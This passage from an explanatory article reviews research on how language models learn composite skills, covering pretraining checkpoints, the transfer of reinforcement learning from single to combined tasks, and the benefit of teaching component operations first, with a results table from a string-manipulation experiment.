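Liu and colleagues call the missing information a composition bottleneck, but part of the loss may have a simpler cause. Removing the composite tasks also removes tasks that closely resemble the hidden one, such as translating into Spanish in capitals when the hidden task is translating into French in capitals.

The method also can't forecast a skill that no checkpoint has yet shown, because it needs prompts that the model has answered correctly. Once a checkpoint can do a task at least occasionally, the method can reconstruct the learning curve for that task without testing all the earlier checkpoints.

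### Limits of the checkpoint evidence

The tasks are tiny, and their designers knew which parts they had built them from. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for debugging a large program or running a customer-support desk. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. The study covered only pretraining, so it can't show what happens when developers train a model further.

The pace of learning also depends on what a model has learned before. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tested models with 254 million parameters on Liu and colleagues' tasks. They trained one model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before ordinary text, and another on the same text alone. The logic-trained model reached an average accuracy of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of text, and finished at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the other. They ran each condition only once at full length,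 and the averages cover only the 17 tasks on which at least one model reached 80%.

Logic is evidently not a prerequisite for these skills, since the other model learned many of them without it. But an early skill can speed up the learning of later ones without being a component of them, so a list of a task's components may leave out something that greatly affects how quickly a model learns the task.

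### Which way training transfers

After pretraining, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn rewards. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared rewarding single skills with rewarding combinations of them.

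The tasks in He and colleagues' study involve data structures (ways of organising information in a computer, such as a list). A single-skill task asks for one change, for example inserting a 4 at a given position. A combined task gives a sequence of changes and asks only for the final result. The researchers trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on single changes and another on sequences. They trained the models on problems of size 5 to 10 and tested them on problems of up to size 30.

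Training on single changes often improved performance on single changes but carried over poorly to sequences. When the sequences mixed insertions and deletions, it gave little or no improvement over the original model. Training on sequences substantially improved performance on sequences, and the resulting model did about as well on single changes as the model trained only on those. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on mixed sequences.

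The contrast was sharpest on a task that splits a list into parts, works on each part and merges the results. All the models were close to perfect on the separate operations. But on the full task, the accuracy of the model trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the lists got longer. The model trained on full tasks did much better, though its accuracy also dropped steeply.

According to He and colleagues, single skills transfer so poorly because errors accumulate and because single-skill practice may not cover the situations that arise in the middle of a long task. In an extreme case, a model that has to insert the numbers 1 to 20 into an empty list, one after another, gets the first nineteen insertions right but always gets the last one wrong. It would score 95% on the twenty insertions tested separately and 0% on the sequence.

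If a wrong first step always ruins the result, a model that completes 90% of sequences must get at least 90% of the first steps right. Good performance on the whole sequence therefore guarantees good performance on its first step, for similar inputs. Testing the steps separately guarantees much less about how well the model will complete the sequence, even if it does well on each one.

Both models trained for the same number of steps, but each training sequence contains 5 to 10 changes, so the sequence model was trained on far more changes. This advantage could explain why it kept up with the other model on single changes. It is a poor explanation for the split-and-merge result, because the other model was already nearly perfect at the separate operations in that task.

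He and colleagues also ran a small test on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Training on requests that need one tool call again transferred poorly to requests that need several, while training on multi-call requests helped with both. A developer who followed Surge AI's suggestion to train tool use first would probably still have to train the model on whole tasks.

### Teaching the component first

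This does not mean that a model can do without the components. The training experiment described for school skills requires learners who lack a component, but He et al. started from models that could already make many of the single changes.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) comes very close to that experiment. The task uses two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Qu taught some copies of three small models only the first operation and taught other copies both. Some copies in each group then saw 100 or 300 worked examples that mixed the two operations. Every copy then received the same reinforcement learning on mixed problems. The table shows how often they solved new mixed problems afterwards.

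| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| First operation, 100 mixed examples | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, 100 mixed examples | 45% | 98% | 31% |
| First operation, 300 mixed examples | 17% | 23% | 40% |
| Both operations, 300 mixed examples | 99% | 99% | 87% |

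With 100 mixed examples, separate lessons on the second operation look like a strict prerequisite, because no model learned the mixed problems without them. With 300, all three models learned some mixed problems anyway. So the lessons were an enormous help but not strictly necessary, and an experimenter who had stopped at 100 examples would have drawn the wrong conclusion. (The copies that learned both operations also received more training in total, which may account for part of their advantage.)

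Qu also reports a possible case of a composite skill appearing before one of its components, but the scores don't show that it did. Before reinforcement learning, the copies with 300 mixed examples and no separate lessons solved a few mixed problems, succeeding in at most 0.5% of attempts, and scored 0% or 1% on the second operation alone. A model that gets the second operation right 1% of the time could solve mixed problems at that rate.

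Two of the three models that had learned both operations perfectly, but had seen no mixed examples, also gained nothing from reinforcement learning. They apparently never produced a complete correct answer, so there was nothing to reward.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found a similar benefit from teaching components first. Their questions about invented people require a model to combine facts it learned in training with new facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning on these questions worked well for new kinds of combination only if the model had first learned both to recall facts and to use facts from a prompt. A model that learned the combined questions directly from worked answers got 90% right when the chain of relationships was familiar, but only 18% when the chain included a relationship that no training question had used.

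These results fit with those of He and colleagues. A model benefits from learning the components first, but it then needs practice combining them, and more practice on the components alone is a poor substitute.

### Order in deployed models

The models that companies release have usually gone through this kind of further training, so their abilities may not reflect the order in which skills appeared during pretraining. A developer can improve a model's performance on a composite task by rewarding that task directly, without testing or separately training its parts. An evaluator who knows that copying came before translation in pretraining still has to test both in the finished model.

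A composite skill can also appear quickly. Before reinforcement learning, Qu's Gemma model with both operations failed all 9,600 attempts at the 150 test problems. After 150 training updates, it succeeded on 48% of attempts on average. Qu later found the likely reason in the training logs. The model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, so reinforcement learning had a few successes to reward.

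All three models scored perfectly on the components and zero on the composite, so an evaluator could not have used either score to distinguish the model that was about to improve from the two that learned nothing. The evaluator would have had to search a much larger sample for rare successes, or run the training and test again.
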